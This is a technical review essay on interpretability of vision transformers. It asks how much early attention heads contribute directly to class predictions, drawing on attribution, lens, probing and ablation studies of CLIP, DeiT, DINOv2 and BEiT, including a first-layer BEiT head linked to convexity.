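In a March 2024 post written with Neel Nanda, Joseph demonstrated Prisma by applying direct logit attribution to a ViT classifier. The scores for "tabby cat" and "Border collie" began to separate from the score for "banana" only at the eighth layer. Any sign of an animal would be enough to tell a cat or a dog from a banana, so the direct contributions of the early layers seem to have carried very little class information in this example. However, this was a single demonstration, and individual heads with sizeable scores of opposite sign could cancel out to give a layer total near zero.

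The first-layer heads that Joseph named after corners, edges and the modulus came from a model with 49 patches in a 7 by 7 grid. If the patches are numbered row by row, the numbers within a column differ by multiples of seven, which presumably explains the name Modulus Head. Joseph found it striking that such patterns emerge in training, since the flattened list of patches does not explicitly mark rows, columns or corners. But each patch has its own position embedding, and a first-layer head can learn a geometric pattern from these embeddings without using the content of the image.

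The patterns fit well with the late separation of cat from banana, because a head that selects patches by their place in the grid is unlikely to add a vector for a particular class. But the vector the head adds can't be determined from the patterns alone.

In *Pruning as a Lens*, Książek, Włodarczyk and colleagues (2026) studied attention patterns in DINOv2, a family of ViTs trained on images without labels. They treated each head's attention weights as a network of links between patches and coloured the patches so that strongly linked ones looked alike. In the 12-layer ViT-B version, the maps for L1H0 and L3H8 showed smooth gradients across the image, which the researchers associate with local filtering. The maps for L0H1 and L0H10 showed a few isolated patches against a uniform background. The researchers call heads that consistently produce this pattern "router" heads and suggest that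 they collect information from the context and pass it on. If so, these heads would influence the logits mostly indirectly, but the maps contain no information about logits.

Head-by-head attribution scores for the early layers of ordinary classifiers remain scarce, even though the 2025 version of Prisma has tools for analysing circuits and viewing individual heads. In *Vision Transformers Through the Looking Glass*, Kubaty, Blazhko and colleagues (2026) came close to producing such scores. For DeiT-S, a small ViT classifier, they calculated what each head adds directly to a class's logit, relative to the average logit of all classes, from each patch it attends to. They then summed these terms over all layers and heads to find which image regions supported the prediction. They grouped the contributions from the initial class token, its attention to itself, the MLPs and the biases into a separate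 remainder. Scoring the early heads would only require summing the same terms by head.

### Why early decoding is hard to interpret

The correct class can rank high even when a layer carries only coarse information. ImageNet's 1,000 classes include roughly 120 breeds of dog. Suppose an early layer separated dogs from everything else but ordered the breeds at random. On photographs of dogs, the correct breed would have an average identifiability of about 0.94 but would come first less than 1% of the time. Real early layers can show a similar gap. In a 2026 measurement described in a later section, identifiability at layer 5 was about 0.95, but accuracy was only about 10%.

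A low score is just as ambiguous, because training fits the output matrix only to final states. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), for example, studied a particle physics transformer that separates two kinds of particle jet. It measured decoding by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen jet of the first kind scores higher than one of the second, with 0.5 being chance. The AUC was 0.575 at the input embedding and 0.366, 0.541, 0.801 and 0.111 after the four particle attention layers. Reversing every prediction at the fourth layer would raise its AUC to 0.889, so that layer held a good deal of information about the class, but the output matrix decoded it with the wrong sign.

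Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026), in *The Explainability Illusion*, found the same reversal in image classifiers. They decoded each patch token and compared the true class's average logit on the object with its average on the background. In the early layers of ViT-B/16, the two averages barely differed. In the second-to-last layer, the object scored higher on 98.4% of images. For DeiT-S, the figure at the same depth was 1.4%, so the background almost always scored higher. The figure was 6.4% for another ViT-B/16 trained with a different optimization method, though this model classified 92.4% of the test images correctly. CLIP and all the other contrastive image–text models in the comparison also showed the reversal.

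They proved that this need not reduce a model's accuracy. Their toy transformer has one attention layer, whose value matrix is a multiple $\alpha$ of the identity matrix. For any positive $\alpha$, and for any $\alpha$ of −1 or below, there are weights that give the same optimal logits at the class token. On average, patches on the object score higher than the background when $\alpha$ is positive and lower when it is negative. This difference disappears as $\alpha$ grows very large in either direction. In effect, the patches can store evidence with the opposite sign or at a much smaller scale, as long as the attention layer reverses or enlarges it on the way to the class token.

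ViTs of the standard types that Vilas and colleagues used all scored above 97% in this comparison, which may be why decoding patch tokens worked so well in their study. The same approach could mislead badly on DeiT-S. Direct attribution at the class token doesn't have this problem, so the direct terms that Kubaty and colleagues calculated for DeiT-S are valid even though its patch tokens decode the wrong way round. But if an early head adds evidence to patches, that evidence may have either sign when decoded with the output matrix.

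For similar reasons, *Looking Beyond The Top-1* (2024) decoded only the class token. On 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, the leading classes of a ViT-L/16 tended to settle in order of rank, starting with the top class. Decoding only the class token still doesn't reveal which layers cause a change. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned copies of ViT-B/16 on blurred or noisy images. In early layers, all the models gave the correct class about the same probability. Those trained on the worst corruption began to give it a higher probability than the others only in a mid-to-late layer. Gao and colleagues suggest that the improvement may be located there, but say this needs further investigation. Fine-tuning could also have taught early heads to extract better edges from blurred patches, which would show at the class token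 only after later heads had collected those edges.

### What trained probes can find

A linear probe replaces the output matrix with a new linear classifier trained on one layer's hidden states, so it can find class information in whatever coordinates that layer uses. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2021) trained such probes throughout several ViTs. In the class-token model, a probe on the average of the tokens did about as well as one on the class token until the last several layers. So for most of the network, the patches together held about as much accessible class information as the class token, although the patches had no direct route to the output. Probes on single tokens performed very poorly in the same model.

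The tuned lens is a more constrained probe because it keeps the model's own output matrix and learns only to match the model's final prediction. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* found that decoding a language model's layers without a learned translation favoured some words over others until the very end of the network. In two small models, the top prediction in more than half the layers was often just the input word.

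Translation helps in early layers, but by a limited amount. *Darkness Visible* (2026) compared the two methods on 204,800 tokens of text in a language model:

| Layer | Correct next token, direct decoding | Correct next token, tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| 3 | 5.0% | 11.7% |
| 8 | 22.7% | 29.7% |

At layer 3, the tuned lens more than doubled the accuracy, but it was still far less accurate than direct decoding at layer 8. Mismatched coordinates therefore explain only part of the weak early results in this model. A tuned lens could also appear accurate by learning to favour common words. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) tested for this and concluded that the tuned lens's early predictions reflected information in the hidden states.

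It is uncertain whether this carries over to images. When a reader of Joseph's post was surprised at how poorly early layers decoded, a reply suggested that those layers' coordinates might not line up with the output matrix and that the results could be misleading until someone checked them with a tuned lens. The post lists this check as an open problem. The closest comparison, *LatentLens* (2026), concerns image tokens inside language models. There, the tuned lens gave slightly more interpretable results than direct decoding in one of four model pairs and worse results in the other three. In one of those three, it helped in early layers but did much worse in late ones.

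Vilas and colleagues object to probes for a different reason, which is that a probe may pick up information that the model does not use. To test this, they trained a probe for every token position and layer of ViT-B/32, using ten examples per class. They then removed tokens from the model in the order of their probe scores and tracked its accuracy. If the scores reflected relevance, removing the highest-scoring tokens first should reduce accuracy much more than removing the lowest-scoring ones first. The probes often classified better than direct decoding in the inner layers, but their scores did not significantly predict which tokens mattered.

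This shows only that a successful probe is weak evidence that the model uses what the probe found. It doesn't show that direct decoding would do better, because Vilas and colleagues compared the probes with their gradient-based scores, which estimate how the class token would respond to more attention on each patch. Those scores measure a patch's influence, which can easily differ from the content that a probe measures. If 20 patches show the same fur, each may clearly indicate a cat, yet removing any one of them wouldn't hurt the model's prediction. Identifiability from the output matrix would have the same weakness as a probe. A fairer test would remove tokens in the order of their directly decoded scores and compare the effect with that of removing them in the order of their probe scores.

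The test also covered only one model, and ten examples per class are few for fitting a classifier on 768 numbers. Most importantly, it doesn't address the opposite error, in which the output matrix misses something the model uses.

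## Replacing or isolating direct contributions

Decoding a layer's output through the output matrix does not show whether the prediction would change without that output. A researcher can test this by replacing an early layer's term in the final sum and leaving the rest of the network unchanged. Gandelsman and colleagues did this for CLIP and found that accuracy barely depends on the early attention layers' direct contributions.

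### Replacing a term in the final sum

Gandelsman and colleagues ran each model on the ImageNet validation set and recorded what every attention layer and every MLP contributed directly to the image vector. They averaged each contribution over all the images. They then rebuilt the image vector of each photograph, using the average in place of the actual contribution for the layers under test. For attention layers 0 to $k$, this gives

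$$M' = M - \sum_{\ell=0}^{k}\left(c^{\ell} - c^{\ell}_{\text{avg}}\right)$$

where $M$ is the complete image vector, $c^{\ell}$ is the direct contribution of attention layer $\ell$ after projection, with the scale of the final normalization held fixed, and $c^{\ell}_{\text{avg}}$ is its average over the images. The contributions of all later layers keep the values they had in the normal run. A head in layer 20 therefore still received the real output of layer 2, even when the final sum contained only layer 2's average.

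In the worked example, replacing the early head's direct contribution with its average would lower the margin for "cat" by only 0.03, because 0.12 of the head's 0.15 score on the cat photograph came from its average vector. The 1.5 points that the head contributed through the late head would remain.

The experiment covered ViT-B/16, ViT-L/14 and ViT-H/14 from OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP. Replacing the direct contributions of all attention layers before the last four with their averages did not change accuracy significantly. These layers include the first third of each network, since even the 12-layer ViT-B has eight of them. Averaging the last four as well reduced accuracy drastically.

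The MLPs contributed little directly at any depth. The table gives ImageNet accuracy after two kinds of replacement, applied separately and together. The "class-token part" is the part of each attention layer's output that comes from the class token rather than the patches.

| Model | Intact | MLPs averaged | Class-token part averaged | Both averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 70.22% | 67.04% | 69.37% | 67.32% |
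| ViT-L/14 | 75.25% | 74.12% | 74.38% | 73.87% |
| ViT-H/14 | 77.95% | 76.30% | 76.89% | 76.29% |

In ViT-B, averaging both did slightly less damage than averaging the MLPs alone, so the costs of separate replacements do not simply add up.

Averaging the part from the class token (the class-token column) lowered performance by only about one point, so most of the late heads' direct contribution must come from the patch tokens. By layer 20 of ViT-L, those tokens have passed through 20 layers of attention and MLPs. Early heads can therefore affect the prediction by changing the patch tokens that late heads attend to, and replacing terms in the final sum does not remove this indirect effect.

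### A stricter test on ViT-L

Gandelsman and colleagues also restricted the late heads. They started with 3,498 short image descriptions written by ChatGPT, such as "An image with dogs", and encoded each as a direction in CLIP's shared space. For each of the 64 heads in the last four layers of ViT-L, an algorithm called TextSpan selected the description along which the head's output varied most. It then removed that direction from the head's output and from the remaining descriptions, and repeated this until it had 60 descriptions.

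In the test, each late head kept only the part of its contribution that lay along its own 60 directions. Every other attention layer and every MLP contributed only its average. The model still classified 72.77% of images correctly, compared with 75.25% when intact.

The limit of 60 directions is mild because each head in ViT-L builds its vector from 64 numbers. Its output therefore varies along at most 64 dimensions of the 768-dimensional shared space, and TextSpan selects its directions within that range. Averaging everything else is probably the severe part of the test.

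Accuracy fell by 2.48 points in total, and by 1.13 points when only the MLPs were averaged. That leaves about 1.35 points for averaging the 20 early attention layers and restricting the late heads combined. The losses are not strictly additive, but the image-dependent part of those 20 layers' direct contributions probably adds no more than a point or two of accuracy.

### What the replacement leaves in place

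The early layers could still add a lot to the logits, because mean ablation leaves constant contributions in place. If a layer added 2 to the "tabby cat" logit on every photograph, replacing its contribution with the average would leave that logit unchanged.

Accuracy is also a coarse measure, because it can change only when the top-ranked class changes. Suppose the early layers raised the margin of the correct class from 3 points to 5 on every photograph. Replacing their contributions would then remove two fifths of the margin without changing any predictions. Accuracy can also stay the same when predictions do change. If the replacement corrected 3% of the predictions and made another 3% wrong, accuracy would be unchanged even though at least 6% of the predictions had changed.

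Replacing direct contributions can affect some kinds of image much more than average accuracy suggests. Balasubramanian and colleagues tested a CLIP model on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds cut out of their photographs and pasted onto land or water backgrounds. Models often use the background to classify the bird, so they do badly on combinations such as waterbirds over land. The researchers replaced the direct contributions of ten components that responded to location but not to birds with averages. Accuracy averaged over the four combinations of bird and background rose from 72.7% to 79.0%, but accuracy on the worst combination rose from 50.7% to 74.4%. Replacing early terms could likewise matter much more for some kinds of image than for ImageNet as a whole, though nobody seems to have checked.

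The CLIP experiment is also stronger evidence about the early layers as a group than about any single head in them, because opposite scores from heads in the same layer can cancel.

The largest omission in these experiments is the early heads' indirect effect, because every late head still received their intact outputs. The small loss of accuracy is therefore equally consistent with the early heads being almost useless and with the whole prediction depending on them.

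### Other architectures and training methods

Balasubramanian and colleagues applied direct-term ablation to six image encoders. Four are ViTs of similar size: a CLIP ViT-B/16, DeiT, DINO and DINOv2. The other two differ in design. Swin restricts attention to small windows that shift from layer to layer, and MaxViT combines attention with convolutions, the local filters of older image networks. DeiT, Swin and MaxViT were trained on labelled ImageNet images, DINO on ImageNet without labels, and DINOv2 and CLIP on larger datasets.

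They replaced contributions with averages from the last layer to the first, which tests whether the early terms can support a correct prediction alone. The OpenCLIP experiment replaced the early terms first, so it tested whether the model needs them while the late terms are intact.

In CLIP and DINOv2, accuracy fell to zero soon after the last few layers were replaced. In the four ImageNet-trained models, it declined gradually and reached zero only after more than half of the layers were replaced. MaxViT lost very little accuracy when its last four layers were replaced. The researchers conclude that ImageNet-trained models hold useful features redundantly across many layers. The concentration of direct effects in the last four attention layers is therefore not a general property of vision transformers. It may depend on the training data, since DINO and DINOv2 have similar designs but fell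 into different groups. However, the two models also differ in other ways.

The evidence for the earliest layers is more uniform. Balasubramanian and colleagues report that the first few layers contributed little to the output in all six models, but they give no separate accuracy figure for those layers. Their procedure may also understate small contributions. Replacing the late layers' contributions with averages adds the same vector to every image, which may raise one class's score above the others by, for example, half a point. An early head that adds 0.15 points to the correct class can't make up that difference, so its contribution would not show up in the accuracy.

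After this test, the researchers analysed individual heads only near the end of each network. For DeiT, DINO and DINOv2, they kept the 12 heads and one MLP in each of the last five blocks, 65 components in total. They summed everything from the first seven blocks into a single vector, so no early head in these models received its own score.

### Keeping one head in twenty

Basile and colleagues removed far more of the direct contributions. They set those of all MLPs, the initial token and 95% of the attention heads to zero, which also removed their constant parts. In a 24-layer model with 384 heads, this left only 19 heads contributing to the final sum. As in the other experiments, these heads had computed their outputs in an intact network.

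The researchers tested the reduced models on ten datasets, including car models, textures, traffic signs, satellite photographs and handwritten digits. For models without a text encoder, they represented each class by the average vector of its training images. One of their methods for choosing heads used no labels and ranked each head by how strongly its output correlated with the model's full output, averaged over images. The table shows mean accuracy over the ten datasets for the ViT-Large versions of five model families, including BLIP, another model trained on image-text pairs.

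| Model | Everything | All heads only | Top 5% of heads | Random 5% of heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP-L | 70% | 62% | 71% | 33% |
| CLIP-L | 69% | 61% | 66% | 31% |
| BLIP-L | 59% | 53% | 58% | 28% |
| DINOv2-L | 63% | 62% | 58% | 23% |
| ViT-L | 58% | 62% | 51% | 32% |

Basile and colleagues did not ablate early layers separately, but counting heads gives a minimum for how many early ones they ablated. The first eight layers of a ViT-Large contain 128 heads. Even if all 19 surviving heads came from those layers, at least 109 early heads lost their whole direct contribution, including the constant part. OpenCLIP-L still matched its original average accuracy. The direct contributions of most early heads are therefore dispensable for these tasks, at least when most of the other contributions are missing too.

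The averages combine results that differ widely between tasks. With only the selected heads, OpenCLIP-L improved from 54% to 74% on handwritten digits but fell from 74% to 70% on SUN397, a dataset of scenes. The digit result suggests that many of the discarded contributions had been making the output worse. Some of those may have come from early heads, but the published figures do not separate them by layer.

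Setting terms to zero also appears to hurt performance more than replacing them with their averages. OpenCLIP-L lost eight points when the researchers removed its MLPs and initial token, whereas OpenCLIP's ViT-L lost only about one point on ImageNet when its MLPs were averaged. The datasets differ, so the comparison is loose, but part of the gap probably comes from constant vectors that averaging preserves and zeroing deletes.

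ResiDual, the method that gives the paper its name, adjusts direct contributions more finely. For each head or MLP, it subtracts the average output and splits the remainder into principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the output varies most. It then multiplies each component by a learned weight and adds up the results:

$$\text{RD}(u) = \sum_j \lambda_j \,\bigl(\varphi_j \cdot (u - u_{\text{avg}})\bigr)\,\varphi_j$$

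where $u$ is the output of the head or MLP, $\varphi_j$ is its $j$-th principal direction and $\lambda_j$ is the learned weight. The network's own weights stay frozen. With about 43,000 such weights, OpenCLIP-L reached a mean accuracy of 92% on the ten datasets. Applying the same kind of reweighting to the final image vector alone gave 84%. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the original model scored 41%, reweighting the final vector gave 64%, and reweighting the separate contributions gave 86%.

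So the direct contributions can contain information that the ordinary sum obscures. This is a reason to distinguish the information available in a head's output from what the model uses for its prediction. ResiDual, which is trained on labelled examples, measures the available information, but its results don't show how much of the improvement came from early heads. Basile and colleagues suggest restricting the method to the first few layers as future work.

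Their measurements of head outputs, which do cover the early layers, show that a single direction dominates mainly in the very first layers. In OpenCLIP-L, the leading direction accounted on average for 50% of a head's variance in layer 0 and 18% in layer 7. In the supervised ViT-L, it accounted for 56% in layer 0, 35% in layer 1 and 15% in layer 7. By the end of the first third of the layers, a head's output therefore varies along many directions, and its direct scores are less confined to one fixed pattern over the classes.

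Basile and colleagues computed each head's principal directions on ImageNet and 13 other image datasets, then measured how closely they matched. The directions of heads in the first layers were almost always nearly identical across datasets, while those of a few heads in the last layers differed markedly. For instance, one late head in OpenCLIP-L stood out on both digit datasets, where its best text descriptions concerned numbers. Early heads therefore seem to write the same general-purpose features for any classification task, which is consistent with their small direct contribution to any particular class.

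In *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) changed attention heads themselves, rather than only removing their direct terms. They reduced a head's attention to the image patches to a tenth of its normal weight, rescaled the weights so that they still summed to one, and let the rest of the network respond. When they did this to each of the 144 heads of a Chinese-language CLIP in turn, the five changes that most improved image retrieval were all in layers 9 to 11. Changing head L11H6 helped most, raising average recall from 79.9% to 81.1%. Heads in the last three layers have few or no later layers through which to act, so most of their effect is direct. The same change to an early head would alter the input of every later layer, so the result could not be compared with a direct attribution score.

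### Turning one head's contribution into a picture

Replacement experiments measure how much accuracy depends on a contribution, but they don't show its content. *Decoding Vision Transformers* (Takatsuki, Joseph and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method that makes a single head's direct contribution visible. The method uses the image encoder of Kandinsky 2.2, an image generator whose diffusion decoder turns a CLIP image vector into a picture by removing noise step by step. The encoder, CLIP ViT-bigG/14, has 48 blocks of 16 heads.

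They began with the Diffusion Lens, an existing technique that sends an intermediate state straight to the final normalization and the decoder. The pictures it produced from the residual stream began to resemble the input at around layer 30. Most of the pictures from single heads looked alike and had little to do with the input, although one head in the last layer, L47H14, produced a snake.

Their own method, the Diffusion Steering Lens, compares two runs. One processes the real image and the other processes random noise. Let $a$ be the output of the chosen head on the real image and $a^{*}$ its output on the noise. The researchers insert an exaggerated version of the difference into the noise run:

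$$a_{\text{new}} = a^{*} + 100\,(a - a^{*})$$

They then hold the outputs of all later heads and MLPs at their values from the noise run, so that no later component can respond to the change. If $z^{*}$ is the final state of the noise run, the decoder receives a picture of

$$z_{\text{new}} = z^{*} + 100\,(a - a^{*})$$

after normalization and projection. Only the chosen head's own term has changed, as in the definition of a direct effect.

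Normalization removes a vector's overall length, so once the factor of 100 makes the difference $a - a^{*}$ much longer than $z^{*}$, the result depends almost entirely on the direction of $a - a^{*}$. This probably explains why factors above 10 gave stable pictures, while lower ones gave noisy output. But it also means that the method shows what a head adds directly while discarding most of the information about how much it adds, so a head worth 0.03 points and a head worth 3 points would produce nearly the same picture if they wrote in the same direction.

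The amplification can also be too weak. If an early head's difference were only a thousandth as long as the final state, multiplying it by 100 would bring it to only a tenth of that length, and the picture would mainly reflect the noise run.

Takatsuki and colleagues applied the method to eight ImageNet images and ranked the heads by how closely their pictures matched the input, as measured by CLIP itself. They found contributions that the Diffusion Lens had missed, particularly from what they call earlier heads. Their example, L36H4, is three quarters of the way through a network of 48 blocks, where the first third ends at layer 15, so it is early only compared with heads in the final layers.

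In one of two checks on the pictures, the researchers ablated individual heads and measured how far the encoder's output moved from the original. Ablating heads whose pictures resembled the input tended to cause larger changes, though this relationship was weaker for the Diffusion Lens. Ablating some heads with closely matching pictures caused little change, which the researchers attribute to self-repair, where later layers compensate for a missing head. Self-repair requires that the later layers were free to respond, so the test seems to compare pictures of direct effects with measurements of total effects. Direct and total effects are similar for a head near the end of the network but can be very different for an early one.

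For the other test, they pasted an unrelated object, such as a flower, onto the images. A vision-language model, LLaVA-NeXT, examined each head's picture and judged whether its main subject was a clearly visible flower. The researchers then ablated the heads that it had flagged, one after another from the last layer back to the first, and tracked whether the output moved towards that of the image without the flower. They compared this with two other procedures:

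- **Selection by effect:** remove a head if doing so moves the output towards the flower-free image by enough to pass a threshold. The researchers treat this as the best achievable result.
- **Random selection:** remove the same number of heads from each layer, drawn only from heads whose pictures showed no flower, and repeat the draw 50 times.

Selecting heads by their pictures did almost as well as selecting them by effect, and consistently better than selecting them at random. Clocks, cars, fences and a Santa figure gave similar results. Because the random selections had the same number of heads in each layer, the advantage can't come merely from choosing influential layers. This is good evidence that the pictures identify heads that carry the added object.

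The procedure provides much weaker evidence about early heads. An early head that responds to the curved edge of a petal would not produce a clearly visible flower, so the procedure would leave it in place even if later layers relied on it heavily. Takatsuki and colleagues acknowledge that early-layer contributions are difficult to visualize, and that both the amplification and the decoder can distort what a picture shows. To study early processing, they propose visualizing the patch tokens. This would cover the vectors that early heads add to patches, which a direct-effect method leaves out.

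## A first-layer head that favours convex shapes in BEiT

The ablation studies of CLIP and the ImageNet models removed early direct contributions a whole layer or more at a time. Arnold and Gröbner scored individual heads in BEiT, where even a first-layer head can write directly to the patches the model must predict. They found that one first-layer head, L0H9, had a weak but consistent direct effect in favour of convex shapes, and that turning it down changed how BEiT completed a partly hidden figure. The weak direct effect may not have caused that change, because the intervention altered the head's total effect.

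### Triangle or dart

A dart is a four-sided shape with a notch in one side, like an arrowhead. Arnold and Gröbner generated 10,000 synthetic darts and masked the region of the notch, so that BEiT had to predict visual codes for the missing patches. Filling the region with the figure's colour turns the dart into a triangle, which is convex, while filling it with background keeps the notch and leaves the shape concave. The researchers placed the masks so that the visible parts were compatible with either completion, and BEiT's predictions reliably favoured the triangle.

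Like this task, BEiT's training involved filling many contiguous gaps, because Bao and colleagues masked rectangular blocks of at least 16 patches rather than scattered patches. But they trained the model on photographs, not flat two-colour drawings.

People also tend to see convex regions as objects and concave ones as background, and there was already evidence of a similar tendency in vision transformers. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *From Local Cues to Global Percepts*, studied a ViT trained as a masked autoencoder, which reconstructs the pixels of hidden patches instead of predicting codes. They found the main direction along which the model's internal activations varied, and used photographs to identify which end corresponded to objects. In drawings where a convex region competed with a concave one, the convex region fell at the object end. Adding a margin around the drawing reversed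 this in one of three examples, so the preference depended on the surroundings as well as the contour.

*Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) trained linear probes on 25 ViTs, including BEiT, to classify patches of photographs as figure or ground, then applied the probes to artificial images without retraining them. In the convexity test, a curved line divided each image into two regions with random textures and colours, and the convex region covered either 20–30% or 70–80% of the area. Probes for most of the models favoured the convex region. Simple rules based on a region's size or position could not explain this preference.

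Neither of these studies connects the preference to a particular head's effect on the output.

### Scoring a head on the two completions

Arnold and Gröbner chose codes that represent the figure and the ground. In simplified notation, the score for head $h$ of layer $\ell$ at masked patch $p$ is

$$s_p^{\ell,h} = (w_{\text{figure}} - w_{\text{ground}}) \cdot a_p^{\ell,h}$$

where $a_p^{\ell,h}$ is the vector the head adds at that patch, and $w_{\text{figure}}$ and $w_{\text{ground}}$ are the output-matrix rows for the two codes. A positive score favours filling the notch and a negative score favours keeping it. This is direct logit attribution with a masked patch as the readout position.

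They call the technique an "attention lens" and cite it as Merullo et al. (2023). The source is *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* by Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023). The conference proceedings list the authors in that order, so the usual short citation would be Yu et al. (2023). Yu and colleagues call the method "head attribution" and credit earlier work, including that of Elhage and colleagues, for the idea of separating the heads and projecting each onto the output.

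The name "attention lens" can cause confusion. Arnold and Gröbner used the model's own output matrix, whereas *Attention Lens* (Sakarvadia, Khan and colleagues, 2023) trains a separate transformation for each head in a language model to translate the head's output into words. A trained lens might reveal information in an early head that the model's output matrix would not, but its readings would not be contributions to the model's actual logits.

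The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) warns that such projections may be less accurate for the outputs of individual components, or for models whose internal coordinates rotate from layer to layer. As with the logit lens, the score may therefore not capture how later layers use L0H9's vector, but it still measures the vector's direct effect.

### A weak early push and strong late disagreement

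Most early-layer heads barely favoured either completion. The exception was L0H9, which slightly but consistently favoured the triangle. Scores were much larger in the later layers, where some heads favoured the triangle and others the concave completion. L9H6 favoured the concave completion, so the evidence for the notch was still present late in the network, but the convex contributions were larger in total.

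Arnold and Gröbner also decoded the whole residual stream at each depth. It showed no clear preference through the early and middle layers, and clearly favoured the convex completion only in the last layer. Taken at face value, this limits how much of the final preference L0H9 can explain directly. Its vector had been in the stream since layer 0, so the net direct contribution that produced the final preference must have come from the end of the network.

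BEiT may have worked out something about the shape before its late commitment. The probes in *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* generally found figure-ground information most readily in the middle layers. That study used unmasked images, so the two results are not directly comparable, but they are consistent if the middle layers represent the figure in a form that the final layers then translate into visual codes. Similarly, Bao and colleagues found that a linear classifier for object classes worked best on the ninth layer of the 12-layer BEiT, not the last.

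### How a first-layer head could favour convexity

Convexity is a property of a whole outline, but a first-layer head's input consists only of separate patches, and the masked patches contain no pixel information.

In some versions of BEiT the masked patches are even more alike. The main model that Bao and colleagues describe gives every patch a position embedding, but MMPretrain's *BEiTPretrainViT*, a public implementation of the training setup, turns these embeddings off by default. It uses a relative position bias instead, a learned number that raises or lowers the attention between two patches according to the offset between them. All the masked patches then enter layer 0 as the same vector. The weight with which masked patch $p$ draws on patch $i$ takes the form

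$$\alpha_{p,i} \propto \exp(c_i + b_{i-p})$$

where $c_i$ depends only on the content of patch $i$, and $b_{i-p}$ only on the offset. The value vector that the head takes from patch $i$ also depends only on that patch's content.

In this version, a first-layer head adds something close to an average of the nearby picture at each masked patch. In a two-colour drawing, nearly every visible patch is all figure, all ground or part of an edge. A head that attends to nearby patches and copies their colour would push the prediction towards the figure's colour wherever much of the figure is nearby. The notch of a dart has an arm of the figure on either side, so such a head could favour the triangle without representing convexity.

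This explanation follows from the architecture, and Arnold and Gröbner do not propose it. A researcher could easily test it by masking patches beside a convex bulge, in places with as much figure nearby as in the notch but where the convex completion requires background. A head that copies nearby colours would still push towards the figure, whereas a head that prefers convexity would push towards the background. Reversing the two colours would separately show whether L0H9 favours one colour. The convexity images in the probing study already vary area and colour in this way, though that study did not score heads.

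If L0H9 turns out to copy colours, "convexity head" would be a misleading name for it. The head could still matter a great deal to the final completion, because later layers need information about the colour surrounding a gap to predict what belongs in it.

### Two missing factors in the score

Arnold and Gröbner's formula has no term for LayerScale or for the final normalization. The first omission matters only if their copy of BEiT uses LayerScale, and the public weights probably do. The Hugging Face documentation describes the available BEiT versions as pre-trained on ImageNet-22k, a collection of 14 million images, and gives an initial LayerScale value of 0.1 for the base size. Bao and colleagues also used the improved variant with LayerScale for the ImageNet-22k experiments in the original paper.

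In MMSegmentation's *Source code for mmseg.models.backbones.beit*, another public implementation, each layer has its own LayerScale vector. Training may have enlarged one layer's output and shrunk another's, so leaving these vectors out distorts comparisons between layers, such as between a weak L0H9 and a strong L9H6.

MMPretrain also applies the final normalization by default in its pre-training model. Because L0H9's score is small, including the missing factors could change its size considerably or even reverse its sign. If the researchers' code applied the factors to the head's output before projecting it, the scores are more reliable than the formula suggests.

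Neither omission affects the scaling experiment, in which BEiT itself processes the altered output with all its usual factors.

### Turning L0H9 down

To test whether L0H9 influences the completion, Arnold and Gröbner multiplied its output by a constant $\alpha$ and left the rest of the network unchanged. A value of 1 leaves the head's output as it is, 0 removes it, and a negative value reverses it. They tried several candidate heads one at a time, with values from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.1, and present the results for L0H9. At $\alpha = 0.3$, BEiT's completions moved from the convex side to the concave side. In their example, the intact model fills the notch to make a solid triangle, while the altered model keeps the notch.

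They did not simply count how often the predicted codes changed, because visual codes lack the fairly stable meanings of words and a count would miss changes in confidence. They compared BEiT's predicted probabilities with two ideal targets, one for each completion, using Jensen-Shannon similarity. The underlying Jensen-Shannon divergence between two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$ is

$$\text{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(P \,\Vert\, R) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(Q \,\Vert\, R), \qquad R = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$$

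where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution departs from another. With logarithms to base 2, the result runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap, and subtracting it from 1 gives a similarity.

Suppose only two codes are possible at a masked patch and BEiT gives "figure" a probability of 80%. Its similarity is then 0.89 to the convex target and 0.39 to the concave one. If turning the head down reduces that probability to 45%, the similarities become 0.65 and 0.73, so the prediction is now closer to the concave target. Arnold and Gröbner plot the two similarities against each other, with a diagonal line where they are equal. The intact model's predictions lay clearly on the convex side of the line, and at $\alpha = 0.3$ they crossed to the concave side.

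This is evidence that L0H9 causally influences the completion, but the size and generality of that influence are harder to judge. The researchers describe the shift as reliable, but their account of the intervention doesn't include the average shift or the share of darts that crossed the line. They also don't report what happened when they scaled the other candidates. If turning down almost any first-layer head made BEiT keep the notch, the result would be weak evidence about L0H9 in particular. The best controls would be heads that had no preference in the attribution scores.

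### Does L0H9 seed the preference?

Arnold and Gröbner propose that L0H9 acts as a "seed", introducing a slight early bias towards convexity that decides the competition between the late heads. The attribution score is evidence for the bias and the scaling experiment is evidence for its consequence, but the two measure different effects. Scaling a first-layer head changes the input to every later layer, so the experiment measures a total effect, and the direct effect's share of it is unknown.

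At least three explanations fit the published results:

- **A direct vote.** L0H9's own vector remains in the final sum, and the late heads are so evenly balanced that a small push decides the outcome.
- **An amplified bias.** Later layers pick up the slight push towards the figure and strengthen it. This is closest to what the word "seed" suggests.
- **A different signal.** Later layers use something else in L0H9's output, such as the position of edges, and the small push measured by attribution is incidental.

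The direct vote seems the least likely explanation. Scaling the head to 0.3 removes only 70% of its weak contribution, and Arnold and Gröbner describe the intact model as firmly on the convex side. In the two-code example, a fall from 80% to 45% is a drop of about 1.6 points in the logit difference. If L0H9 had a direct score of 0.2, scaling it would directly remove 0.14 points, reducing the probability only from 80% to 78%. The other 1.45 points would have to come through later layers. These numbers are invented, and the real split can't be recovered from the paper's main measures because the head scores are in logits and the effect of scaling is measured in similarities.

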